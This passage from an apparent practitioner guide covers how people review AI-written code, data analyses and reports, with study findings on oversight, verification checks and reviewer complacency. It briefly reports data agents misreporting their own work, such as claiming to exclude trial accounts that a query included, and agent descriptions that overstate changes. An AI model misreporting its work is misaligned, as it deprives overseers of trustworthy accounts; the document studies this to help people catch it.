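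Rejecting a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and accepting one took 97. Kaufman and colleagues also listened to ten programmers think aloud. When the programmers decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. If nothing looked suspicious, they often didn't try to break the assertion. A reviewer should therefore try at least one awkward example on a test that looks fine, and work out the expected answer by hand before running it.

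### Interpret the result and check the repair

In five of the 35 attempts where people produced evidence of the silent defect, they didn't see what it meant. A reviewer who enters refunds of 30 and 20 and sees a balance of 80 might suppose that the first refund is still being processed, or that the page needs reloading. They might also look only for the newest refund, see the 20 in the list as expected, and think the test has passed.

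Having "50" on paper makes the mismatch harder to explain away. If the reviewer has an innocent explanation, they can test it by reloading the page or waiting a minute. They shouldn't move on until they know why the number is 80.

In another four attempts, people recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. With the refund change, an obvious repair is to add together all of a day's refunds for an invoice. The balance is then 50, as it should be. But a staff member who clicks twice on a refund of 30 now refunds 60, which is what the agent was trying to prevent in the first place. The reviewer needs to run two tests on the repaired code:

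- Refunds of 30 and 20 on one day leave a balance of 50.
- A double click on a refund of 30 leaves a balance of 70.

Code can pass both tests if the refund form gets a new number each time someone opens it. A double click then sends the same number twice, while a second real refund sends a different one. The team should keep both.

### Decide, and record why

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a silent defect. Seeing their results halfway through barely changed this. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to approve a change.

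People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with their usual rating. Of the sixteen people who fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one said the opposite. Successful attempts also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for failed ones. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference in search time was smaller. A reviewer who finishes in half their usual time should at least ask why.

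The reviewer does better to decide from the list of risks. If each risk has a test that could have failed and didn't, the reviewer can approve the change. If a test failed, the reviewer sends the change back. If a risk depends on something the reviewer doesn't know, such as how often customers return goods, they should ask before deciding. Writing the list and running the tests might add half an hour to the two or three hours of reading.

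Reviewers should send some changes back before reading them closely, because preparing a change for review is the contributor's work. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, respondents were more willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason tied to the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a contributor who answers questions.

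Reviewers' accounts of their work may also differ from the records they leave. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, most respondents said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at first but checked them in largely the same ways as other people's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI tools, and 16% had a comment from a person.

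In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, people were about as likely to take part in reviewing an agent's change as a person's. They took part in reviewing 30% of agents' changes and 31% of people's changes, with unreviewed changes included in the totals. But 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests.

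A reviewer may give an instruction like that after reading the code carefully, or to get the tests to pass without reading anything. The records don't show which happened. The remaining comments aren't all evaluations either, because Duma and colleagues put remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") in the same category as detailed criticism. They also had to count a silent approval as no review, since it leaves no trace of what the reviewer did.

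To learn which approvals involved a real check, a team can ask reviewers to include one sentence with each approval saying what they tested. For the repaired refund change, it might read: "I entered refunds of 30 and 20 on one day and got 50, and a double click refunded only once." A reviewer could make this up, but they would at least have to know which test mattered. A colleague who doubts it can repeat the test in two minutes.

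## Reviewing an analysis or report that an AI produced

A developer who tests the refund change knows that the balance should be 50. A finance manager who asks an agent for last year's revenue by region usually doesn't know what the total should be, and there are rarely any tests. The agent writes some code, runs it once and delivers a table, and nothing in the table shows whether the total is right.

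### Fifty customers counted twice

Suppose the invoicing company has 1,000 customers. Of these, 950 have one office and pay 1,200 a year. The other 50 have an office in the north and another in the south, and pay 6,000 a year. Revenue is therefore

950 × 1,200 + 50 × 6,000 = 1,440,000.

The payments table doesn't include regions, so the agent joins it to a table of offices. A join matches rows from two tables by a shared value, here the customer number. Each customer with two offices matches twice, so the joined table has 1,050 rows, and the agent counts those customers' payments in both regions. It reports revenue of 1,740,000. The table has only 5% too many rows, but the total is 21% too high because the duplicated customers are the large ones.

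Nothing crashes, and both regional figures look plausible. If the manager suspects duplicates and tells the agent to remove identical rows, the total stays the same, because each customer's two rows list different offices. To correct the total, someone has to decide which region these customers belong to, which can't be determined from the data.

### Errors that don't stop the program

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes similar failures, such as an agent saying it left out trial accounts when its query included them. *Fail Loudly* (2026) measured how common silent errors are on 1,054 benchmark tasks. An agent that repeatedly checked its own work still gave a wrong answer without warning in 405 of them (38%). A system with more checks during the run did so in 289 (27%). It also left fewer tasks unanswered (24 instead of 84), so it didn't reduce silent errors by refusing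 hard tasks. A routine revenue table is probably easier than these tasks, but 27% is still a high rate of silent errors for someone who has to sign the result.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI system in daily use whose 4,286 tests kept passing during most of its silent failures. The most productive way to find these failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would. The comparison with the tests is partly circular, because the failures were selected as ones the tests had missed. The finding is still a good reason to read a finished report as its audience will.

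### How analysts check an AI's work

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 22 professionals checking analyses by an early OpenAI tool. The study covered 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error. In one of the flawed analyses, the AI was asked how many products customers had returned, but it counted units instead.

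In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts started by reading the explanation or the code to see what the AI had done. Some became confident because the steps matched what they would have done. That is risky, since the steps in the revenue example are also sensible in outline. Other analysts caught errors by comparing the output with what they already knew. One saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another thought 2,800 flights to one city in a day was a lot. The study didn't compare how well these approaches worked.

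*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a reasonable procedure can mislead people. It reports three studies of 12 people each with a web search agent. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

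In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that the list helped. The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the answer.

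### Tools that show each operation

Analysts could check an AI's analysis more easily if they saw what each step did to the data. WaitGPT, a tool by Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), draws a diagram of the AI's code as the AI writes it. Each filter, sort or join appears as a box, and the user can open the resulting table. Twelve postgraduates judged whether analyses were correct, some with the diagram and some with only the commented code.

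| Fault in the analysis | Correct judgements with the diagram | With code only |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted values as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Left duplicates in (two tasks) | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Combined figures wrongly | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All faulty analyses | 24 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

The diagram seems to have helped most with the sorting fault, which anyone can see by opening the table. It helped little with faults where the AI had left out a step, probably because the diagram has no box for a missing step. Nearly half of the judgements about duplicates were wrong with or without the diagram. Yet 10 of the 12 participants said the diagram made them more confident in the results.

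Warnings can show reviewers what is missing from an analysis. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people two data tasks each. People who saw an agent's raw logs succeeded in 5 of 10 tasks, while those who had summaries and warnings succeeded in 9 of 10 with each of the two tools tested. The groups are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

Over half of the warnings concerned assumptions about the data that the agent hadn't verified. Participants asked for a revision seven times after warnings about method, such as testing a model on only one split of the data, but only twice after warnings about what the data meant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people act on a warning when the fix is obvious but not when it requires knowledge of the subject. So a reviewer could easily fail to act on a warning that some customers have two offices.

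*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) displays long analyses as a timeline that links each finding to the data columns behind it. Users rated its usability 87 out of 100. Given the WaitGPT result, a team choosing such a tool should also ask for error counts.

### Scientists who accept more and test less

Many people who analyse data have little training in testing. In mid-2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who program, nearly all at US universities, for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. They asked about four practices that help catch mistakes, including code review and testing, and 191 respondents weren't familiar with any of them.

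Among scientists who used AI, those who used these practices less and those with less programming experience tended to feel that AI made them more productive. Together these factors explained only 4% of the variation in perceived productivity. The best single predictor was how many lines of AI-written code a person typically accepted at once, which explained about 10%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they validate. The survey can't confirm this because it didn't measure whether anyone's code was correct. Some respondents also accepted long blocks of code intending to rewrite them, and beginners may actually gain the most. Most respondents used ChatGPT in a browser, and very few used coding agents, which produce far more code at once. Even so, a research group shouldn't treat its members' sense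 of speed as evidence that their results are sound.

### Remembering what a report claims

Whoever signs a report will have to answer questions about it. The best-known evidence on whether people remember text they wrote with AI is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), to which Oertel and colleagues trace the term "cognitive debt". In the study, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. The ChatGPT group reported the least ownership of their essays and remembered them worst. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, 83% of them (about 15 people) couldn't quote their essays accurately, compared with 11% (about 2 people) of those who wrote unaided.

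Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Claims that the effects persist after people stop using the tool are based on this session, the weakest part of the study. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that the results section and the discussion contradict each other about which group quoted better in this session. They estimate that the whole study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining how they chose the tests, and that weaker connectivity between brain regions doesn't necessarily mean less thought.

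The gap in quoting is too large to dismiss as chance, and it fits Bergh and Vassar's finding that students who used ChatGPT remembered less of their code. But as Stanković and colleagues note, reciting a sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood the argument. People who used a search engine quoted about as well as those who had no tools, so using a tool doesn't by itself seem to cause poor quoting. The study gives some reason to expect that a manager who prompts for a report will remember little of its wording, but no good reason to think that using AI has harmed the manager's brain.

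### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Paoli (2025) wrote in the business magazine *Fortune* that the report cited nonexistent academic papers and contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. A researcher noticed the errors, not Deloitte or the department. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model to help produce the report.

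Deloitte apologised to the department in a letter of 14 October 2025. CFO Dive reported that the firm refunded over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The following month, Fortune (2025) covered similar allegations about a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

Tracing the references would have caught these errors. In emails the department later released, a media enquiry lists references that an academic doubted, including a book with a publisher, a year and page numbers. Such details suggest that someone has read the book, but an AI can produce them just as easily for a book that doesn't exist. A library catalogue would show within minutes whether the book exists. Checking the made-up quotation would have taken slightly longer, because the reviewer would have had to search the judgment for the words.

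Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. If that's true, the findings never depended on the sources that were corrected, and readers couldn't tell which sources they did depend on.

### Four checks before signing

If the revenue report is short, the finance manager can check it in about an hour and a half. Nobody seems to have tested these four checks together, though the analysts in Gu and colleagues' study used several similar ones.

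**A reviewer can check a report by recomputing one headline figure independently.** The manager adds up the year's payments in the billing system and gets 1,440,000 instead of the report's 1,740,000. This takes ten minutes and doesn't require reading any code. The check has to use data from before the join, because an agent that adds up the joined table again will get the same wrong total. Small differences can have harmless causes, such as a payment that arrived on the last day of the year, so it helps to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

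**Counting rows before and after each filter or join can reveal errors.** Here the count rises from 1,000 to 1,050, which is a reason to check the join. But if 50 other customers had no office on record, a common type of join would drop them, cancelling out the 50 extra rows and leaving the total at 1,000. Counting distinct customer numbers as well would show that only 950 customers were left. An agent can print both counts after every step.

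**Reviewers should check that every source exists and trace a sample of claims to their sources.** Looking up whether a source exists is quick enough to do for all of them, and a sample can miss invented ones. If one reference in ten is invented, checking ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one, and checking 20 has an 88% chance. Reading the passage to see whether it supports the claim is slower, so reviewers can do that for a sample. If one source turns out to be invented, the whole report needs checking.

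**A reviewer can vary one disputed choice.** After correcting the total, the company still has to decide where to count the 50 customers with two offices. Suppose 500 single-office customers are in the south and 450 are in the north, and 35 of the 50 receive their bills in the north.

| How the analysis treats customers with two offices | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them in both regions (the agent's error) | 840,000 | 900,000 | 1,740,000 |
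| Counts them where they receive their bills | 750,000 | 690,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Splits their payments equally | 690,000 | 750,000 | 1,440,000 |

Both corrected versions are defensible, but they differ on which region brings in more money. If the company plans to hire sales staff in the larger region, the report should give both versions, or at least explain which one it uses and why.

Anyone who has done these checks can say how many customers the total covers and where they found the figure they compared it with. A manager who signed the report but can't answer either question probably read only the finished table.

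## Testing whether someone can answer for the code, and recovering code that no one understands

Working code is poor evidence that anyone understands it, so a team has to question whoever approved it, just as it can question the manager who signed the revenue report. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) had 16 developers use a coding agent to build three additions to a program that turns formatted text into web pages. All 48 attempts passed the supplied tests within the 15-minute limit. The developers then answered questions about what they had just built, with the project still open, and typically scored about 6 out of 16.

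The questions may have been hard, so this doesn't mean they understood only a third of their code. But they had all delivered working code that most of them would have struggled to explain to a colleague.

### Four tests of understanding

The times here are rough guesses for a change like the refund feature.

| Test | Time | What a good result suggests | How someone could pass without understanding |
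|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the change without looking at it | 10 minutes, plus a listener's time | They know the reasons and how the parts fit together | By repeating the agent's description |
| Predict the result for a new input | 3 minutes | They know the rule the code follows | By knowing the business rule, or guessing |
| Make a small change without AI | 20 to 60 minutes | They can find the right place and work there | By relying on well-organised code |
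| Find seeded defects in that code | 5 minutes, plus 10 to plant them | They know the details | By being good at spotting slips |

Asking for an explanation is the best first test because it is the only one of these tests that brings out the person's reasons. The listener should ask about something the description leaves out, such as what happens if the program stops after paying the customer but before saving the refund. The listener must also either know enough to recognise a wrong answer or check the answer against the code afterwards.

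Reviewers should not be able to see the code when they are asked to predict its behavior, because a decent programmer can probably work out the answer on the spot by reading it. Balepur and colleagues showed the snippet when they asked how a change to it would affect the page, which may be why those questions didn't distinguish agent users from chatbot users.

Asking someone to make a small change is the test closest to the real job, but the result is hard to interpret because good code can make up for weak understanding, as it did for Balepur and colleagues' agent users. The time someone takes to find the right file may be more informative. Still, students with higher comprehension scores did better at extending their games when the analysis controlled for the quality of their first version, so a short quiz does seem to measure something useful in practice.

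Seeded defects say less about one person than one might expect. At the rates Oertel and colleagues measured, and if each fault is a separate chance, an author would find all four planted faults about 61% of the time, and a stranger would still do so about 20% of the time. Speed separates them better, since strangers took twice as long. Whoever plants the faults should use a throwaway copy of the code, so that none can reach customers. (Planting faults across a whole review queue serves another purpose, which is to measure attention.)

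An agent can draft the questions. Balepur and colleagues had a model write questions about each student's code, then gave 12 of them to two students who hadn't seen the code. The two got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the answer choices didn't give the answers away. A team can do the same check by trying its questions on a colleague who has never opened the files and dropping any the colleague can answer.

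### What people's own ratings are worth

It would be easier to ask developers whether they understand the code. But more than half of Oertel and colleagues' participants gave their self-written and AI-assisted code the same rating. There was little room for a difference, because all 33 people gave their own code 4 or 5 out of 5, and 27 of them also gave the AI-assisted code 4 or 5.

Higher ratings did go with faster searches, though the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 35% less time per fault for each extra point. Balepur and colleagues also found that students' ratings correlated with their actual understanding.

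People may be more candid when the gap in their understanding is large. Of the 33 students in the survey by Pinto and colleagues, who had built whole applications with agents, 58% said they couldn't explain the code to a colleague and 61% didn't know where each feature was. But their ratings of their own knowledge correlated more strongly with their confidence as programmers (0.60) than with how much of the generated code they had read (0.35). Good programmers may have understood more, or confident people may rate themselves highly whatever they have read. With 33 students, the difference between the two correlations could also be chance.

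Developers may rate their understanding of code more accurately after trying to explain it. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. A team that wants ratings should therefore ask for them after the explanation, and take a low rating more seriously than a high one, because a developer who admits to not understanding the refund code is probably right.

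### Three questions about the refund change

Suppose the team fixed the refund defect as suggested earlier, by giving the refund form a new number each time someone opens it. A few weeks after the merge, a colleague asks the developer responsible for refunds to answer these questions without opening the files.

| Question | What an owner should answer |
|---|---|
| Why does each refund form get its own number? | So that a double click counts once and two real refunds count twice. The first version used the invoice number and the date, which couldn't tell these apart. |
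| An invoice is for 100. Someone opens the form, enters 30 and clicks twice, then opens the form again and enters another 30. What is the balance? | 40. The double click sends the same number twice, so it counts once. The second form has a new number. |
| We want to refund in a second currency. Where would you start? | With the stored record, which holds an amount but no currency. The balance calculation and the check that refuses excessive refunds would both need to convert amounts. I'd have to ask finance which exchange rate to use. |

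Wrong answers to the balance question also show how a developer misunderstands the code. A developer who answers 70 probably has the old version in mind, in which the second refund overwrote the first. One who answers 10 thinks every click counts as a refund. A question like "What is the balance after one refund of 30?" would not test whether someone understands the code, because anyone who can subtract would get it right.

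The last answer includes something the developer doesn't know, which is fine. An owner needs to be able to distinguish what the code determines from what someone else decides.

The test takes two people about ten minutes. If the developer can't answer, the team should either give them an afternoon to learn the code or choose another owner. People are more likely to memorise answers if a poor result counts against them or if the questions are always the same. The tests aren't working if everybody passes them but outages still last too long because nobody knows which file to open.

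### Institutions that ask for explanations

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, now requires a video with every paper. The organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. They worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their talks.

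STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027. If each has a video, the recordings would total 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, but a recording is a fairly weak test of understanding. The authors choose what to cover and can rehearse a script, and nobody can interrupt with a question. A paper with many authors also needs only one who understands it. The organisers call the policy an experiment, and they won't announce paper decisions until February 2027.

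A live examination is harder to rehearse. Pinto and colleagues include an individual oral defence in their course, and they suggest asking students to defend a few of the criteria their software has to meet, as a low-effort way to check understanding.

Open-source projects mostly rely on the contributor's word. Linux kernel contributors must be able to defend what they submit, and other projects can now adopt ready-made rules. A project that uses AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026) doesn't accept "code you cannot explain line by line". AI Contribution Policies' *Human Voice* (2026) welcomes AI-written code if the contributor fully understands it and can explain it. Both require people to write their comments in their own words, so a maintainer's questions during review partly test whether the contributor understands the code. A contributor can still paste the question into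 a chatbot and reword the answer. It would be harder to fake an answer on a call when asked to predict the code's behavior, but few volunteers have time for calls with strangers.

Some projects refuse AI-generated work, so their maintainers don't have to test whether contributors understand it. In November 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 such projects, including the browser engine Servo. However, maintainers often can't tell who has broken such a ban. *What should an AI policy actually govern?* (Brooks, 2026), a guide from the software company Red Hat, puts human accountability ahead of bans on particular tools.

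### Recovering code that nobody knows

Suppose the developer who answered for the refund code leaves, and nobody else can answer any of the three questions. The code is now what programmers call legacy code, even if an agent wrote it last spring. A commentary published by O'Reilly repeats a remark that AI-generated code is legacy code from the day it is written.

People sometimes take over code after its authors leave. In 2019, Guilherme Avelino and colleagues examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found 315 that had lost their main developers. New developers took over 128 of these (41%). They named lack of time and difficulty getting access as the main barriers, so incomprehensible code may not be why the other projects died.

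For the refund code, one developer could work through five steps:

1. Trace one real refund from end to end.
2. Draw the parts and their connections.
3. Write tests that record what the code does now.
4. Change or rewrite one part by hand.
5. Record the reasons found along the way.

The developer enters a refund in a test copy of the service and follows it from the form to the stored record, the new balance and the customer's invoice, noting each file it passes through. This might take an hour.

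The best evidence for starting this way comes from one person. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, asked ten advanced students, all with some industry experience, to finish the registration feature in an unfamiliar program of 35,000 lines. Only one of them began by trying the program as a user would and following a registration through the code. That person worked without AI, finished in 29 minutes, compared with 48 for the next fastest, and was the only one who never got stuck. Another participant was still searching for examples of a function by its name after 40 minutes. The fast finisher may have been the best programmer of the ten, although several others had more experience.

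Next, the developer draws the parts from memory and corrects the drawing against the code. Anderson and colleagues used similar sketches and some questions to judge how well people understood the program. The two people with high scores had finished the task, and the two with low scores had not. But the researchers measured understanding after the task, so finishing it may have produced some of that understanding.

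Chou and colleagues tested a diagram that a model drew. Half of their developers had a graph of the program beside the chat, showing up to eight parts by what they do ("duplicate detection") rather than by file name. It updated as the agent worked. Both groups earned 44 points in total on the questions about what they had built, but from different questions:

| Points earned for knowing | With the graph | With chat only |
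|---|---|---|
| How parts relate to each other | 37 | 27 |
| Exactly where something is in the code | 7 | 17 |

With eight people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The difference in speed was clearer, as people without the graph took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while people with it kept roughly the same pace. Someone repairing an outage needs to know both how the parts relate and where they are, so the refund developer should write file names on the drawing. They can then use it to lead a colleague through one refund, which also serves as the explanation test and gives the team a second person who knows the code.

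Michael Feathers's 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* introduced characterization tests, which record what code currently does. The developer runs the code on an input and saves the output as the expected result. If a later edit changes that output, the test fails and somebody has to decide whether the change was right.

Such tests also preserve faults. If the team had written them before finding the refund defect, one would have recorded 80 as the balance after refunds of 30 and 20. The developer should therefore label them as recording current behaviour that nobody has confirmed is correct. An agent can write hundreds of these tests in minutes, and they are useful protection, but the developer will learn little from them. The developer will probably learn more by writing ten by hand and predicting each result before running the code, because a wrong prediction shows where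 the drawing is wrong.

After that, the developer rewrites one part without AI, perhaps the hundred lines that calculate the balance. The team doesn't have to merge the result, because the aim is for somebody to make the decisions that writing the code involves. Rewriting can also reveal gaps in the tests. If the new version passes them all but gives a wrong balance, a test is missing.

Finally, the developer records the reasons in short decision records like those described earlier, noting whether each reason came from a person, a document or a guess. "Support confirms that customers often return goods twice in a day" is much more useful to the next reader than an agent's plausible explanation of the same line. Some reasons will be lost because the people who knew them have left. Marking these as "unknown" keeps the next developer from treating accidental behavior as a rule.

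At a rough guess, the five steps take five and a half hours in total. The team estimated earlier that having someone who understands refunds saves about six hours over two years, so the recovery is barely worth doing for the time saved, but clearly worth doing if refunds could stop working for a day. Recovering an understanding of a whole system takes longer than a day. In 2010, Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus found that developers who joined a large project took up to a year before the number of tasks they completed each month levelled off. Once task difficulty was taken into account, the developers kept improving for all three years of the study.

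### Using AI during the recovery

In Anderson and colleagues' study, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the task, compared with one of the five without it. The groups are too small for this to mean much, and the sessions took place in early 2025 with a model that is now old. A current agent could probably finish the feature by itself, but that wouldn't help a team that wants somebody to understand it.

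Participants with and without ChatGPT both spent about two-thirds of their time trying to understand the program, so having ChatGPT didn't remove that work. But it did let some people finish with gaps in their knowledge. Of the six people with a middling score, all three without ChatGPT failed, while two of the three with it succeeded.

ChatGPT could also reinforce a mistake. One participant described the program wrongly in their prompts, got advice based on the same misunderstanding, and never finished. Another followed a wrong suggestion about how two functions connected and spent the next hour looking for the resulting error. Someone recovering the refund code can reduce this risk by asking the agent where to look and then running the code to check the answer.

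Some coding tools have a learning mode, such as the one Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025, which leaves small pieces of the program for the user to write. This fits the evidence that writing and asking questions help people learn. But Shen and Tamkin, Oertel and colleagues, and Balepur and colleagues all tested ordinary assistants or agents. Balepur and colleagues leave it to future work whether switching an agent's mode would reduce the loss. Until someone measures that, a team shouldn't count time in a learning mode as proof of understanding. It could ask the three refund questions of developers who used the mode and developers who didn't, and compare their answers.

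### What the time buys

In this table, "measured" means an experiment recorded both the time and the result. "Inferred" means a related experiment suggests the gain, and "untested" means the gain is a guess. The times in the inferred and untested rows are guesses for the refund code.

| Activity | Time | Understanding gained | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short method by hand | 25 min | Found 88.5% of planted faults | Measured (Oertel and colleagues) |
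| Produce a short method with an AI chat | 15 min | Found 80% of planted faults | Measured (Oertel and colleagues) |
| Have an AI write everything | 19.5 min | 39% on a quiz | Measured, 4 people (Shen and Tamkin) |
| Have an AI write the code, then ask it questions | 24 min | 86% on the same quiz | Measured, 2 people (Shen and Tamkin) |
| Build with an agent, using chat only | 45 min | 5.5 points out of 16 | Measured, 8 people (Chou and colleagues) |
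| Build with an agent and a graph of the program | 45 min | 6 points out of 16 | Measured, 8 people (Chou and colleagues) |
| Trace one request from end to end | 1 hour | Where each step happens | Inferred from 1 person (Anderson and colleagues) |
| Draw the parts and correct the drawing | 30 min | How the parts connect | Inferred (Chou and colleagues) |
| Write ten tests of present behaviour, predicting each result | 1 hour | What the code does in unusual cases | Untested |
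| Rewrite one part by hand | 2 to 3 hours | Some of an author's knowledge of that part | Inferred (Oertel and colleagues) |
| Record the reasons found | 30 min | Mostly a benefit to the next reader | Untested |
| Use a coding tool's learning mode | Varies | Perhaps some of what writing and asking questions teach | Untested |

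## Keeping reviewers alert over months

A developer who has just learned the refund code will probably review the next change to it carefully. After forty uneventful changes, the same developer may begin to skim, for the reasons the experiments on complacency suggest. Airlines, airports and hospitals have dealt with this problem for longer than software teams, so most of the evidence on preventing it comes from them.

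### Practising on the tools' failures

Letting people see a system fail keeps them alert much better than warning them that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, half the students had an aid that caught all ten faults, while the other half had one that missed two.

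All the students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Later it missed another, and finally it gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
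| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 74% across both groups | 74% across both groups |

By the second fault the aid missed, the students who had only been warned did about as well as those who had practised, so they seem to have learned from one real miss what the others learned in practice. But seeing the aid miss faults didn't make anyone more sceptical of its diagnoses. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, people who practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but watched the system no more closely when the aid was silent.

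Reviewers therefore need practice with each way their tools can fail. The invoicing team could spend an hour on four old changes: one where the AI reviewer missed a fault, one where it recommended deleting a necessary check, one where the agent's description was overstated, and one that was sound. Each reviewer would decide what to do with a change before learning what happened. Without the sound change, reviewers could do well by rejecting everything.

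The students took the test on the same day as the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts for months. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people seemed to stay careful only briefly after a visible failure. Every two months is a reasonable guess for how often to repeat the exercise. The exercise won't prevent every mistake, since about a fifth of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that contradicted it.

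### Rare faults and planted ones

Serious faults are also easy to miss because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search mock X-ray images of luggage for particular objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, people also spent less time searching when the objects were rarer.

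Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches from a game in which players inspect luggage. Players found illegal items in 92% of cases when the items appeared more than 1% of the time, but in only 27% when they appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff attributes this to people adjusting to how often each item appears. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not account for the whole gap. Some misses in the laboratory are also hasty button presses, which people catch if they can correct their last answer, as a code reviewer always can.

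Many airports deal with this by adding pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require it, and that airports also use the results to identify screeners who detect too few threats. Its wide use is only weak evidence that it works, because real bombs are so rare that an airport can't easily count how many its screeners miss. The pictures can also look artificial, so screeners may get better at spotting them without getting better at spotting real weapons.

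The equivalent in code review is a seeded defect. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 substantial changes a month, one in 50 has a serious fault, and the reviewer finds half of these faults. The reviewer will then find one about every five months. If the team also seeds one serious defect a month and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the reviewer will find a serious fault, real or seeded, every five or six weeks. This adds one review a month to the reviewer's work.

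Players were sensitive to how often each item appeared, which fits Bahner and colleagues' finding that practice with one kind of failure didn't help with another. A reviewer who gets used to finding plus signs changed to minus signs may be no better at noticing a wrong assumption about customers. The team should therefore plant faults like those that have reached customers before. For example, it could change a discount-code feature to store each use under the customer and the date, so that a second use on the same day overwrites the first.

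### Accountability and second reviewers

Reviewers are already formally accountable for what they approve, but whether this makes them more careful seems to depend on what they expect to be held accountable for. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors with an automated aid, but those accountable for responding quickly did not. A company that judges its engineers mainly by how many pull requests they merge is making them accountable for speed.

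*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students, who identified targets in a simulated combat task using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable.

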